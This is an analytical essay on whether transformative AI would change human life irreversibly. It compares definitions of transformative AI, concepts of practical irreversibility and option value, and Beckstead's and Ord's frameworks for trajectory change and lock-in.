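# Whether transformative AI would change the course of human life irreversibly

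## The claim and where it comes from

Transformative AI is a term from AI policy research for artificial intelligence that would change society on the scale of the great technological shifts of the past. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the term on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. The definition is based on an AI system's effect on the world, so a system could qualify without thinking like a person or matching people at everything.

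Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, added a stronger condition by reserving the word "transformative" for AI that could cause "practically irreversible" change in the course of human life and progress. This means, roughly, change that no motivated group could undo with the means it has. Their precedents are electricity, nuclear weapons and the steam power of the industrial revolution. If AI is like these, societies will not be able to try it and then reverse its effects. It is not immediately clear how much of this is a prediction about AI and how much follows from the definition.

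### The definitions they set out to repair

Karnofsky was writing for an organisation that had to decide where to spend money, and he wanted to know how large the effects of AI could possibly be. His rough definition was AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgement, as he admitted, so he added a more detailed version with three alternatives, any one of which would do:

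- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of the world's wages.
- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

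None of these requires consciousness, and the first and third do not require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. A system could qualify through its abilities in a few important fields. Karnofsky believed that the agricultural and industrial revolutions had brought "fundamental, permanent changes in the nature of civilization", so irreversibility was part of his thinking from the start, but he did not make it a condition.

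Other writers define transformative AI differently. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, described capabilities that could "radically transform welfare, wealth, or power". He compared this change to the arrival of nuclear weapons and, at the upper end, to industrialisation. Baobao Zhang and Dafoe, in a 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, defined it by long-term impacts that "may be as profound as the industrial revolution", and the Center for the Governance of AI's *About us* page uses the same wording. Gruetzemacher himself, in an earlier survey of experts, had set the threshold at AI that replaces humans for at least half of all economically useful work.

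Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, used the term in yet another sense. He described a spectrum from narrow AI, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to superintelligence, and placed transformative AI somewhere in the middle, leaning toward the general end. This definition is based on capability and implies nothing about society. Horowitz credits it to a talk by Dafoe, who elsewhere defined transformative AI by its effects, which suggests that the term was used loosely.

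Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone objected mainly that the definitions were vague. It was unclear what would count as a "radical" change in welfare or power, or how anyone would recognise a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The threshold of half of all work looks more precise, but they pointed out that it gives only a lower bound and that it is unclear which work is economically useful. Consultancies and governments were also applying the word to AI that already existed. Deloitte reported on how AI was transforming finance, and the White House declared that AI was "quickly transforming American life". Two people could therefore agree that AI would be transformative when one meant better accounting software and the other meant the end of wage labour.

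In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who came across the organisation's definition misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" had accustomed them to something much smaller. To correct this, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The chart shows a much larger change after the industrial revolution than for the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. His only evidence that readers misunderstood the definition is the organisation's experience, but it fits the confusion in the published definitions.

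### General-purpose technologies and the three levels

For a firmer basis, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone turned to the economic history of technology, much of which concerns general-purpose technologies. Following the economist Richard Lipsey and his colleagues, they define a general-purpose technology as one that starts with much room for improvement and comes to be widely used, for many purposes, with many spillover effects, meaning effects on parts of the economy far from the one that developed it. The usual examples are the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine and the computer. By 2018 leading economists were suggesting that AI would be the next. Horowitz came to a similar view from the study of military power. He argued that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile or a tank, because it is an "enabler" that goes into many other technologies.

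Some of history's largest changes don't fit well into the category of general-purpose technology. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy, yet few people would class them as a general-purpose technology, since their uses are limited. The agricultural and industrial revolutions seem to have gone beyond anything a single general-purpose technology has done. To show this, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot war-making capacity, GDP per head, the share of people in extreme poverty and the share living in a democracy from 1700 to 2000. In their reading, no single technological transformation changed all four measures in the way the industrial revolution did.

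That comparison is slightly unfair to the single technologies. The paper also lists five clusters of innovation since 1770, following Robert Ayres, and the industrial revolution covers the first two. The comparison therefore sets one cluster against two, over a period in which each cluster built on the ones before it. Steam power also complicates the comparison because it counts both as one general-purpose technology among others and as the start of the industrial revolution. In an early version of the paper, the two authors asked why steam had led to change on a different scale from electricity and left the question for others to answer.

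They argue that the change was practically irreversible in every case. The cases differ in breadth (the number of aspects of life that a change reaches) and in extremity (the size of the change relative to its period). They use these two dimensions to distinguish three levels.

| Level | What the AI must have the potential to cause | Historical analogue | AI that might qualify, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
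| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Facial-recognition surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Practically irreversible change broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Existing learning algorithms, once in use across most of society |
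| Radically transformative | Change that is equally broad and also extreme enough to shift the main measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that perform essentially all economically relevant tasks |

The 2019 version had only two levels, transformative and radically transformative, and three dimensions: generality, fundamentality and extremity. The final text, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) published in the journal *Futures*, added a narrow level. It covers technologies like nuclear weapons, which change one part of life irreversibly and leave much of the rest unchanged. A key sign of the middle level, transformative, would be a rise in productivity throughout the economy.

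Karnofsky uses "transformative AI" for what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative AI." AI with effects as far-reaching as electricity's would therefore be transformative by their definition but not by his. They set the lower threshold deliberately. Many researchers thought that AI on the scale of the industrial revolution was centuries away or impossible, and the lower threshold gave them a concept they could discuss. It also drew attention to large changes that might arrive well before any machine had human-level abilities.

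A change confined to one domain can be extreme within it, as nuclear weapons were, and may matter more than a broad but mild change, so the levels are not strictly in order of importance. The boundaries between them are also not firm. The paper acknowledges that AI surveillance could lead to "robust authoritarianism" and autonomous weapons to a war between great powers on an unprecedented scale, and either outcome would affect far more than policing or the battlefield. It also acknowledges that, because the levels are defined by results, anyone who assigns a particular system to a level ahead of time is guessing.

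### How much is true by definition

The definition of transformative AI requires only the potential for irreversible change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone stress the word "potential" because nobody can be certain in advance how far a given kind of AI will change society, and they wanted a term people could use before the outcome was known.

Under this definition, it is true by definition that transformative AI *could* change human life irreversibly, just as a flammable liquid can burn. Saying that it *would* do so adds a forecast, since a flammable liquid can also go unburned for years. No definition can settle whether the AI that companies are building, or will build, is transformative.

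The two authors offer suggestions on that question but not much evidence. They write that surveillance and autonomous weapons could have irreversible effects if states used them widely. In an October 2021 revision, they thought it plausible that transformative AI would arise over the following decade, possibly through scaled-up language models. They had earlier judged it very unlikely that radically transformative AI would appear suddenly, without lesser transformations to give warning. These are reasonable judgements by analogy, but none rests on a study of whether people who had come to depend on AI could stop using it.

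The claim means something different under other definitions of transformative AI. If the term means AI that does half of all economically useful work, the change might be reversible, because a society might be able to take that work back. Under the capability definition that Horowitz used, the question of irreversibility is entirely open. Under Karnofsky's definition, the answer depends on whether a transition "comparable to" the industrial revolution must be comparable in permanence as well as size.

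Later writers have not settled on one definition. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry, a reference page for people who work on AI safety, still used Karnofsky's definition when it was last updated in September 2023. López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente (2024), in *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?*, follow Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone in adopting the term, but define it as AI that could induce "significant and far-reaching transformations across civilization", without mentioning irreversibility. So an author who predicts transformative AI is not necessarily predicting irreversible change. It depends on which definition the author uses.

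In a footnote to the note on its definition of transformative AI, Open Philanthropy explained that it did not necessarily expect effects on the scale of the industrial revolution within the next few decades, but saw a decent chance that developments in that period would more or less "lock in" such effects for later. It compared this with the industrial revolution itself, whose eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it still lay ahead. If that is right, the point of no return can pass long before anyone feels the consequences, and modest effects today would be poor evidence that AI's impact is reversible. However, the same reasoning makes the claim hard to refute, and the footnote gives no argument for the 1810 date.

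### Three claims in one phrase

Even with the definition fixed, people who call a change irreversible can mean quite different things by it.

"Irreversible" may mean that nobody could practically withdraw the technology. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, for example, find it "unimaginable" that people could go back to a time without electricity.

People who say that transformative AI would change the course of human life irreversibly may mean that civilisation would take a path it would not otherwise have followed. The industrial revolution is the usual example, since output, population and living standards all left their earlier course.

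Or they may mean that certain values or institutions will stay in place for a very long time. None of the listed precedents has done that, so the example has to be hypothetical. Dafoe describes a "robust totalitarianism" in which advanced lie detection, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors shift power from the public to a few leaders. If the shift went far enough, the public might never again be able to remove its rulers.

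Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Nobody can withdraw electricity, yet by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's own account, electricity alone did not shift the measures of human well-being as the industrial revolution did. The industrial revolution put civilisation on a new path but hardly froze political institutions, since the share of people living in democracies is one of the four measures whose course changed. And a regime could in principle lock in its institutions without keeping the technology, by using AI to destroy its opponents, scrapping the system, and then ruling for centuries.

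Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not distinguish the three senses of irreversibility. They argue that electricity is irreversible by asking whether people could live without it, and that steam power is irreversible by pointing to changes in the economy and in ways of life. The conclusion of their two-level version uses the phrase "irreversibility or lock-in" as if the two terms were interchangeable. Their historical cases support the view that some technologies stay for good, and lend some support to the view that a few of them redirect civilisation. Their only support for the view that values or institutions could stay fixed over very long periods is the possibility that AI surveillance leads to lasting authoritarian rule.

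In the 2021 revision, they also raise a case that points the other way. They observe that the effects of colonialism have seemed locked in for many nations, and that radically transformative AI might erase or deepen the inequalities colonialism left behind. On this view, a technology that nobody can withdraw could weaken inequalities that had looked permanent.

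## What "practically irreversible" means

Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, reject two senses of "irreversible" because each puts nearly every change in the same class, which makes the word useless. In the first sense, every change is irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon when he could have worked. He can work tomorrow, but he can't get that afternoon back. In the second sense, almost nothing is irreversible, because people with unlimited time, energy and money could rebuild nearly anything.

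A useful meaning has to lie somewhere in between, and writers often don't say where. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the scientific literature and found that 74.7% of the articles that made substantive use of these terms did not define them. Some researchers used "irreversible" to mean that a thing was gone for good, while others meant only that it would not come back within the period or region that interested them.

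### The test, clause by clause

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do define their term. A societal change is practically irreversible, in their sense, if nobody could undo it with "the will, knowledge, and resources of any motivated group" at the time when the change has occurred. They chose the word "practically" because it is very hard to be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. For irreversibility itself they follow Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, and set three conditions:

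- The effects of the change last a long time.
- Revoking the change is impossible or extremely costly.
- The change creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent, meaning that nothing else could do the same job.

Verbruggen treated reversibility as a matter of degree. His scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as its absolute end, and he placed a change on it according to its duration, its revoking costs and the availability of substitutes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone turned these three variables into conditions that a change either meets or fails. That is convenient for a definition, but they give no threshold for what counts as long or extremely costly.

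Their examples don't settle what "practically irreversible" means. They call electricity practically irreversible because trying to eliminate it would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. By that test, a change qualifies if reversing it would be disastrous, even if it is physically possible. Yet they also describe the QWERTY keyboard as essentially locked in, although switching to a new layout would not cause any deaths.

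Under the phrase "any motivated group", a change is practically irreversible only if even the most capable group in the world could not reverse it. It is unclear whether everyone acting together counts as a group. No single nuclear-armed state can abolish the others' arsenals, but all of them together could dismantle every warhead. The arsenals are therefore reversible if those states count as one group, but can be called practically irreversible if only groups that already act together count.

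Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone explain in a footnote that the change must already have happened, not be under way or expected. This requirement is hard to apply even to past changes, because the spread of a technology has no obvious end, and it means that nobody can run the test on AI yet. The footnote also seems to make the test depend on the knowledge and resources people have when the change is complete. A change that people undo fifty years later, with a technology nobody had at the time, could therefore still have been practically irreversible when it occurred.

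### Irreversible for whom

Pols and Romijn, who work on ethics and innovation at Eindhoven University of Technology, answer the question about the group by building it into the definition. For them a change is always irreversible *for* someone. It is irreversible for a party X if and only if:

1. X can expect the effects to last for X's lifetime or longer.
2. X lacks the capacities and resources to undo the effects and cannot acquire them.
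3. The effects include the end of something that X has reason to consider non-substitutable, or the creation of something that X has reason to think has no functional equivalent.

X can be one person, a village, a country or all of humanity. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible if humanity could not reverse it even by working together. One of their examples is the melting of the Greenland ice sheet. A change is locally irreversible if only some people are unable to reverse it. A community that loses its forests or its water may be unable to restore them, although a coordinated international effort could.

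They also object to defining irreversibility by function alone. If the Eiffel Tower fell down and France built an exact copy, the copy would attract tourists and carry antennas as well as the original, but many people would not regard it as the same tower. This criticism is a little unfair to Verbruggen, who says substitutability depends on how much weight people give to a thing's strict identity versus its performance. It is a stronger objection to Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who kept the functional condition and left out identity.

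The reference to a lifetime gives "long-lasting" a definite meaning, but it produces odd results when the time left is very short or very long. For a man of ninety, a five-year closure of the local park may well count as irreversible. If X is humanity, the effects have to last as long as the species does, and nobody knows how long that will be. A claim of universal irreversibility is therefore a forecast of what people will be able to do for as long as the species exists.

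The local version is clearly better for a report on a single village, but claims about the course of human life need something closer to the universal version. The two can lead to opposite conclusions about the same AI system. For example, if a government can switch off a surveillance network but the people it watches cannot, the network is irreversible for those people but not universally.

### Unable and unwilling

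Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test is ambiguous because they list "the will" among the things a group might lack. A reader could assume a group determined to undo a change and consider only whether it has the knowledge and resources. Or the reader could call a change practically irreversible if no real group is willing to make the sacrifices needed to undo it.

The two readings differ on popular changes. A government could close every school in the country, but hardly anyone wants it to. Mass schooling is therefore reversible if we assume the will to undo it, but practically irreversible if that will has to exist. The word "motivated" favours the first reading. The electricity example favours the second, because a fanatical enough movement might accept the deaths and wreck the power grid anyway. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone probably had in mind a group with strong but sane motives, which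 leaves much to judgement.

The two kinds of permanence end in different ways. A change that nobody has the means to undo lasts until someone acquires them, while one that those in power could undo but prefer to keep may end with an election, a coup or a change of mind. Evidence that a technology is expensive to remove therefore helps us assess only the first kind. Much of the worry about AI-equipped authoritarian governments concerns the second kind, which only political evidence can help us assess.

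Pols and Romijn discuss a case in between, where some people want the change undone and others have the power to undo it. They use the political theorist Iris Marion Young's term "structural injustice" for arrangements that put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while giving others wide opportunities. Such arrangements are hard to correct because the people who would gain most from changing them lack the capacity to do so, while those who can change them have the strongest incentives to keep them. One of their examples of local irreversibility is a law against homosexuality, since the gay people it harms cannot repeal it themselves. The government may repeal it one day, but Pols and Romijn advise policy-makers to treat any such law without an expiry date as permanent.

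That is sensible advice for a parliament deciding whether to pass the law. As a prediction it is weak, because governments do repeal laws.

People can be unwilling to reverse a decision even when they have no conflict of interest. Sunstein describes a ruling by Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, on an American law that requires officials to study environmental effects before they act. Breyer thought it risky to let a project begin before the study was finished, partly because people may have a deep-rooted reluctance to tear down what they have built. The officials would still be free to stop the project, but they would be much less likely to do so.

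### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Sunstein doubts that any clear line separates the reversible from the irreversible, and suggests looking at how much it would cost to restore what was there before. He then distinguishes two concerns that people describe as "irreversibility." One, from economics, is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea with the example of a redwood forest that could be preserved as wilderness or logged. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that logging would bring in $100 million, whether it happens this year or next. As wilderness, the forest is equally likely to be worth $160 million or $20 million, and a study will determine which within a year. The average is $90 million, so logging looks like the better choice today.

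An owner who waits for the study will keep the forest if it proves to be worth $160 million and log it for $100 million if it proves to be worth $20 million. The expected value of waiting is therefore (160 + 100) / 2 = $130 million, which is $30 million more than logging at once. The owner should wait if the delay costs less than $30 million.

Waiting is worth $30 million more than logging now only because logging is irreversible. If the owner could hand back the $100 million next year and receive the same forest, logging now would also be worth $130 million. If undoing the logging costs *c* million dollars on top of the refund, the advantage of waiting is ½ × min(*c*, 60) million dollars, where 60 is the gain from having the valuable forest (160) instead of the timber money (100).

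| Extra cost of undoing the logging | Would the owner undo it if the forest proved valuable? | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Nothing |
| $20 million | Yes | $10 million |
| $40 million | Yes | $20 million |
| More than $60 million | No | $30 million |
| No amount would suffice | No | $30 million |

The last two rows have the same value because once undoing a change costs more than the owner would gain, the change might as well be impossible to undo. This suggests reading "extremely costly" in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition as costing more than anyone would gain from the reversal. A billion dollars would then be an extreme cost for undoing some changes but not others.

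Fisher later listed three conditions under which a reversible choice has this option value: the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. AI fairly clearly meets the first condition and probably meets the second. The third is the point in dispute, so an appeal to option value cannot prove it.

Option value does not always favour caution either, because every choice may involve irreversible losses. Sunstein points out that money spent on cleaner energy cannot be recovered, and that cutting fossil fuel use may lead to more nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Pols and Romijn imagine the last tigers about to kill the last antelopes. Shooting the tigers saves the antelopes, but a species dies out either way, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer one outcome. Likewise, a government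 that holds back a medical AI system to keep its options open cannot later save the patients who died in the meantime.

Sometimes people are better off with fewer options. Sunstein gives the examples of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens' song, and of constitutions, which societies adopt partly to restrain themselves later. Irreversible changes can therefore be good, and some people work hard to bring them about.

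The other concern in Sunstein's account is the loss of something unique. People who mourn an extinct species mean that no sum of money and no other animal could take its place. Sunstein does not conclude that unique things are infinitely valuable, since people trade them off against other goods all the time. A later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), adds losses for which people can do something to restore the earlier state, but not enough.

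Often only one of these two concerns applies. A company cannot recover money it has spent on advertising, for example, but nothing unique has been lost. An irreversible loss can also be unimportant. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but does not call for a special policy to prevent it.

### Three things people call reversal

A city might install cameras with facial recognition, use them for ten years and then vote to get rid of them. Workers could take the cameras down within a few months, so the decision is quite easy to reverse in the sense that the city can withdraw the technology.

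Undoing the effects is harder. Some residents may have gone to prison because of a false match. A protest movement may have broken up because its members feared being recognised. Other agencies may hold copies of the footage. The city can release prisoners and compensate them, but it cannot restore the years they spent in prison.

Returning to the former path is harder still. The city's politics, crime and public life would have to become what they would have been if nobody had ever put up a camera. This is impossible on a strict reading, for the same reason that nobody can get back an afternoon spent on tennis. A looser reading requires only that the later years turn out roughly the same. Even then, somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the cameras, because no one can observe it directly.

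A society can achieve one kind of reversal without the others. Taking down the cameras would not free the prisoners. Residents might also regain much of their privacy while the cameras stay up, for instance if a court barred the police from using the pictures. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone apply their test to societal change, which suggests that they mean a technology's effects, but their argument about electricity concerns withdrawing the technology. They also say that warfare will never be the same now that the world knows how to use nuclear weapons, which is a claim about effects that would remain even if every warhead were scrapped.

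### Four test cases

Pols and Romijn count the death of a language, when its last speaker dies, as universally irreversible. That seems right for a language that nobody ever wrote down or recorded. Where texts and a grammar survive, people can learn it again, as happened with Hebrew, which returned to everyday speech after many centuries of use mainly in prayer and scholarship. The grandchildren of the last speakers usually have another language for trade and conversation. On a purely functional view, that language is a substitute, so the loss fails Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's third condition, the functional one, though few people who care about the lost language would accept this conclusion.

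The same disagreement arises over extinct species. If the Javan rhinoceros died out, another large herbivore might take its place in the ecosystem, but people who value the rhinoceros for itself would still regard it as irreplaceable. If geneticists one day bred a near copy from preserved cells, someone who cares about the forest might consider the loss completely reversed, while someone who cares about the animal might see only a good imitation.

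The Tanzanian government granted foreign investors 99-year leases on land that smallholders used. Pols and Romijn argue that this change may not be irreversible for the country but certainly is for the farmers, who will be dead before the lease runs out. Under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test, the lease is probably reversible, because a determined government could buy the investors out. That result is correct for the country but of little use to the farmers. The case also shows that withdrawal may achieve little. If an investor cleared the woodland, went bankrupt after five years and left, the plantation would be gone and the farmers would still have no wood.

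Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone exclude racial and gender biases in computer vision and language software from their framework, because humanity has made much progress on such issues in the past century, which makes them "reversible to some significant degree". This is reasonable for the software, since a company can retrain a biased system or stop using it, and nothing suggests that the whole world would be unable to do the same.

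But this argument overlooks several problems. The past century's progress was mostly against human prejudice, so it is indirect evidence about software. A century is also longer than a lifetime. If biased hiring software keeps a woman out of her profession for thirty years, the change is irreversible for her by Pols and Romijn's definition, even if her granddaughter never faces the same bias. The phrase "to some significant degree" also makes reversibility a matter of degree again, after Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone had replaced that scale with a yes-or-no test. If partial progress is enough to make bias reversible, it should count in the same way for surveillance or autonomous weapons, which they keep in the framework.

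### The objection from later technology

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone say that AI can be radically transformative if it reverses social trends that people had thought practically irreversible, such as the inequalities left by colonialism. They treat this as a promising subject for research, but it is the hardest problem for the definition.

If AI did reverse these inequalities, one possibility is that people were wrong to think them practically irreversible. In that case, present judgements about what will prove irreversible deserve much less confidence, because people have very little evidence about the effects of advanced AI, whereas they had generations of evidence about the effects of colonialism.

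The other possibility is that the inequalities were practically irreversible until AI existed. This fits the wording of the test, which refers to the means available once the change has occurred. But then "practically irreversible" means "irreversible with the technology of the day", and such a change may last only until the next important invention. The test can then conflict with the condition that effects be long-lasting. A change that people could not undo in the year it happened, but did undo twenty years later, passes the test but arguably isn't long-lasting.

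The objection is more serious for AI than it was for earlier technologies. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that future systems could automate substantive parts of the scientific process. If so, people would have new ways to undo changes just as AI was causing them, and the more capable the AI, the riskier it would be to assume that its effects would last. Sunstein makes a related point about the environment, that later generations will almost certainly be richer and know more than the present one, and so be better able to handle the problems they inherit.

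Undoing an effect does not return people to their former path. AI might raise incomes in former colonies to the level of the countries that ruled them, but this would not bring back the states, languages and lives that colonial rule destroyed, or show what those societies would have become. Pols and Romijn draw on an example of a man who loses a glass of water and receives a piece of bread. The bread may compensate him, but it is no substitute for the water. Equal incomes might compensate former colonies in the same way. The inequalities could then be reversible even though colonialism had permanently changed the course of these societies.

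Later technology also cannot restore what has left no trace. If a language died unrecorded, future linguists will have nothing to work from, however good they and their machines become.

Undoing a change can become easier or harder over time. In Verbruggen's account, revoking costs fall as knowledge grows and rise as people become more dependent on a technology. Pols and Romijn add that irreversible harms often leave communities less able to recover from the next one, and Sunstein warns that waiting can take choices away from people in the future. So although people in the future will have better tools, they won't necessarily find a given change easier to undo.

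The most important exception is a change that eliminates or controls the people who would have to reverse it. Human extinction would leave nobody to use any later technology. A regime that controlled research and weapons could decide which technologies its subjects received, so this kind of long-run lock-in would survive many inventions that could in principle end it.

Anyone who claims that a change will be permanent must therefore explain why later technology would not undo it, for instance because the information needed to do so has been lost or because nobody free to act would want to. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone offer no such explanation for AI in general, and their test does not require one. They make the weaker claim that AI could cause changes that people could not reverse with the means they had at the time. Such changes would still be serious, since one that took sixty years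 to undo would outlast most of the adults who saw it happen.

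## What it means for a trajectory to change

A change can be practically irreversible and still make almost no difference to the long run. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, gives the light bulb as an example. If Thomas Edison had not invented it, someone else would have done so later. Nobody could undo the invention now, but its main long-run effect was to give people electric light somewhat sooner.

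Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition doesn't cover this point. It concerns whether anyone could undo a change, not whether the change would have come anyway.

### The counterfactual test

To find out whether an event changed a trajectory, we have to compare the path that followed it with the path that would have followed without it. Comparing the present with the past instead can overstate or understate the event's effect. Suppose a country's income doubles in the thirty years after it builds a railway. If income would have risen by 90% anyway, the railway has made the country only about 5% richer than it would have been. Conversely, a treaty that prevents a war may change the trajectory a great deal while leaving life much as it was before.

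On a strict reading, nearly every event changes the trajectory of human life irreversibly. A delayed train affects who meets whom, and so who is born, and history never returns to exactly the same course. Beckstead avoids this problem by treating the trajectory as a rough summary of how the future unfolds, including wealth, technology, science, culture and happiness. Two futures with entirely different people can then have the same trajectory.

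A claim that AI would change the course of human life also needs to specify the alternative it is being compared with. Without Edison, the light bulb would have arrived a little later, but the difference would have been much larger if no inventor had been able to make one. Similarly, if several companies are close to building a powerful AI system, one company's decision to go ahead may bring it forward by only a few months, even if a world with such systems would be very different from one that never built them. Someone who thinks AI is coming regardless can still believe that the way it arrives will make a lasting difference, for instance because one government controls it before the others.

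Beckstead distinguishes trajectory changes from proximate benefits and from speeding up development. Saving a child's life has the proximate benefit that the child lives, and it may also speed up development very slightly by helping the country's economy. A trajectory change alters where things are heading. His examples are the rise of Christianity, the American Constitution and the writings of Karl Marx. The men who wrote the Constitution could easily have written a different one, and it is now hard to amend. These examples are judgements about history rather than findings, since a different constitution might have led to much the same politics.

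Human extinction would be the most extreme trajectory change in Beckstead's sense. Some later writers use the term more narrowly. *Past and future trajectory changes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses it only for improvements to the long-term future that do not come from preventing an existential catastrophe, which is extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose argument Beckstead was criticising, replied that sufficiently good civilisations might all approach the same best path. If so, most differences between them would eventually disappear, and only disasters that kept a civilisation off that path would matter in the long run. Beckstead agreed that this was a key question, but thought many different long-run outcomes might be stable. Neither had evidence that could settle it, since nobody has observed an advanced civilisation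 for that long.

### Ord's four kinds of change

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes these distinctions precise with a curve whose height, v(t), is the value of humanity at time t. For a classical utilitarian, this would be all the happiness in the world at that moment minus all the suffering. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve from now until humanity's end at time τ, which equals the average height v̄ multiplied by τ. The value of changing the trajectory is the area under the new curve minus the area under the old one.

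This requires value to be something that can be added up over time. Ord also gives distant value the same weight as present value, whereas economists usually give it less. He then describes four idealised changes:

- An **advancement** moves the whole future path earlier by a fixed number of years, δt.
- A **speed-up** compresses the path by a factor γt, so that, with a 1% speed-up, people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101.
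- A **gain** raises value by a fixed amount, δv, at every moment.
- An **enhancement** multiplies value at every moment by a factor γv.

Advancements and speed-ups change when things happen, while gains and enhancements change how good they are. The value of changing the timing depends heavily on what ends humanity. If the cause is external, such as the sun burning out, the date stays fixed, and people who reach a high level of value sooner enjoy it for longer. But if the cause is a technology that people invent, faster progress would bring the end forward too. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

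Suppose the value in each year rises evenly from 0 to 100 over 1,000 years and then stays at 100 until humanity ends in year 10,000. The climb is worth 50,000 units and the plateau 900,000, for a total of 950,000.

Suppose everything happens ten years earlier. People skip the first ten years of the climb, which were worth only 5 units. If the end date stays fixed, they also get ten more years on the plateau, worth 1,000 units, so the future improves by 995. If the end also comes ten years earlier, they lose the 5 units and gain nothing. Raising the plateau by 1% instead adds one unit a year for 9,000 years, or 9,000 units.

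| Change | Ord's formula, with a fixed end date | Effect with a fixed end date | Effect if the end date moves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of 10 years | About (v(τ) − v(0)) × δt | +995 | −5 |
| Speed-up of 1% | About (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γt) × τ | +495 | −9,406 |
| Gain of 1 unit | δv × τ | +10,000 | Does not apply |
| Enhancement of 1% | (γv − 1) × v̄ × τ | +9,500 | Does not apply |

The enhancement in the table is worth slightly more than the higher plateau because it improves the climb as well.

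The gain from an advancement depends on the length of the future only through the final level of value. If the plateau lasted until year 100,000, bringing everything forward by ten years would still add only 995 units, while making the plateau 1% higher would add 99,000. An advancement can therefore be permanent, with every later development coming ten years early, and still have little effect on the total.

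The same arithmetic applies to much larger changes. Suppose that AI shortened the climb from 1,000 years to 100. With a fixed end date, the future would be worth 995,000 units instead of 950,000, an increase of 45,000. People alive at the time would see this as the most dramatic event in history, but in this example it would add exactly as much to the future's value as raising the plateau by just 5%.

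The result depends on the made-up shape of the curve, and the timing would matter more with a shorter future or a slower climb. It also depends on adding up value across thousands of years, which many people would find a strange way to judge their own society. But the result still shows why the size of a transformation is poor evidence of its long-run effect.

### Changes that would have come anyway

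Ord points out that a speed-up may be only an advancement. If an event that speeds up progress was bound to happen eventually, causing it now only brings it forward. He thinks this is probably true of the agricultural revolution, because farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world. He is less sure about the industrial revolution, since scholars disagree about whether it would have happened at all if it had not started as it did.

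Gains and enhancements face the same problem. A scientific discovery benefits everyone who lives after it, but another scientist would usually have made it later, so the lasting benefit is smaller than it looks. Ord's exceptions are saving something irreplaceable, such as a species, and improving values shortly before they become locked in. He argues that existential catastrophes meet the standard more easily, because the loss is permanent by definition. In the example above, raising the chance that humanity survives a near-term danger from 80% to 81% would add 9,500 expected units, which is 1% of 950,000.

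A change that is practically irreversible for the people who live through it may be short-lived by the model's standards. Ord suggests counting a change as lasting if it persists for at least a tenth of humanity's future, though he admits that any cut-off is arbitrary. In the example, that would be 1,000 years. A 1% improvement to the plateau that wore off after only sixty years would add 60 units.

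Ord's curve is less useful for questions about political order because it records only how valuable each period is. Two futures under completely different governments would have the same curve if people were equally well off in both. Finding out whether AI would permanently change institutions therefore requires tracking the institutions themselves.

### Long-run lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman propose a suitable definition in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They say an important feature of the long-term future is locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having more than a trivial probability.

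Suppose four political systems each have a 25% chance of dominating the world in the long run. After a war, one has a 97% chance and the others have 1% each. The war has locked in that system, even if its leaders could change it whenever they liked. If the chances had moved only to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, most people would not call the change lock-in, but the definition gives no exact threshold.

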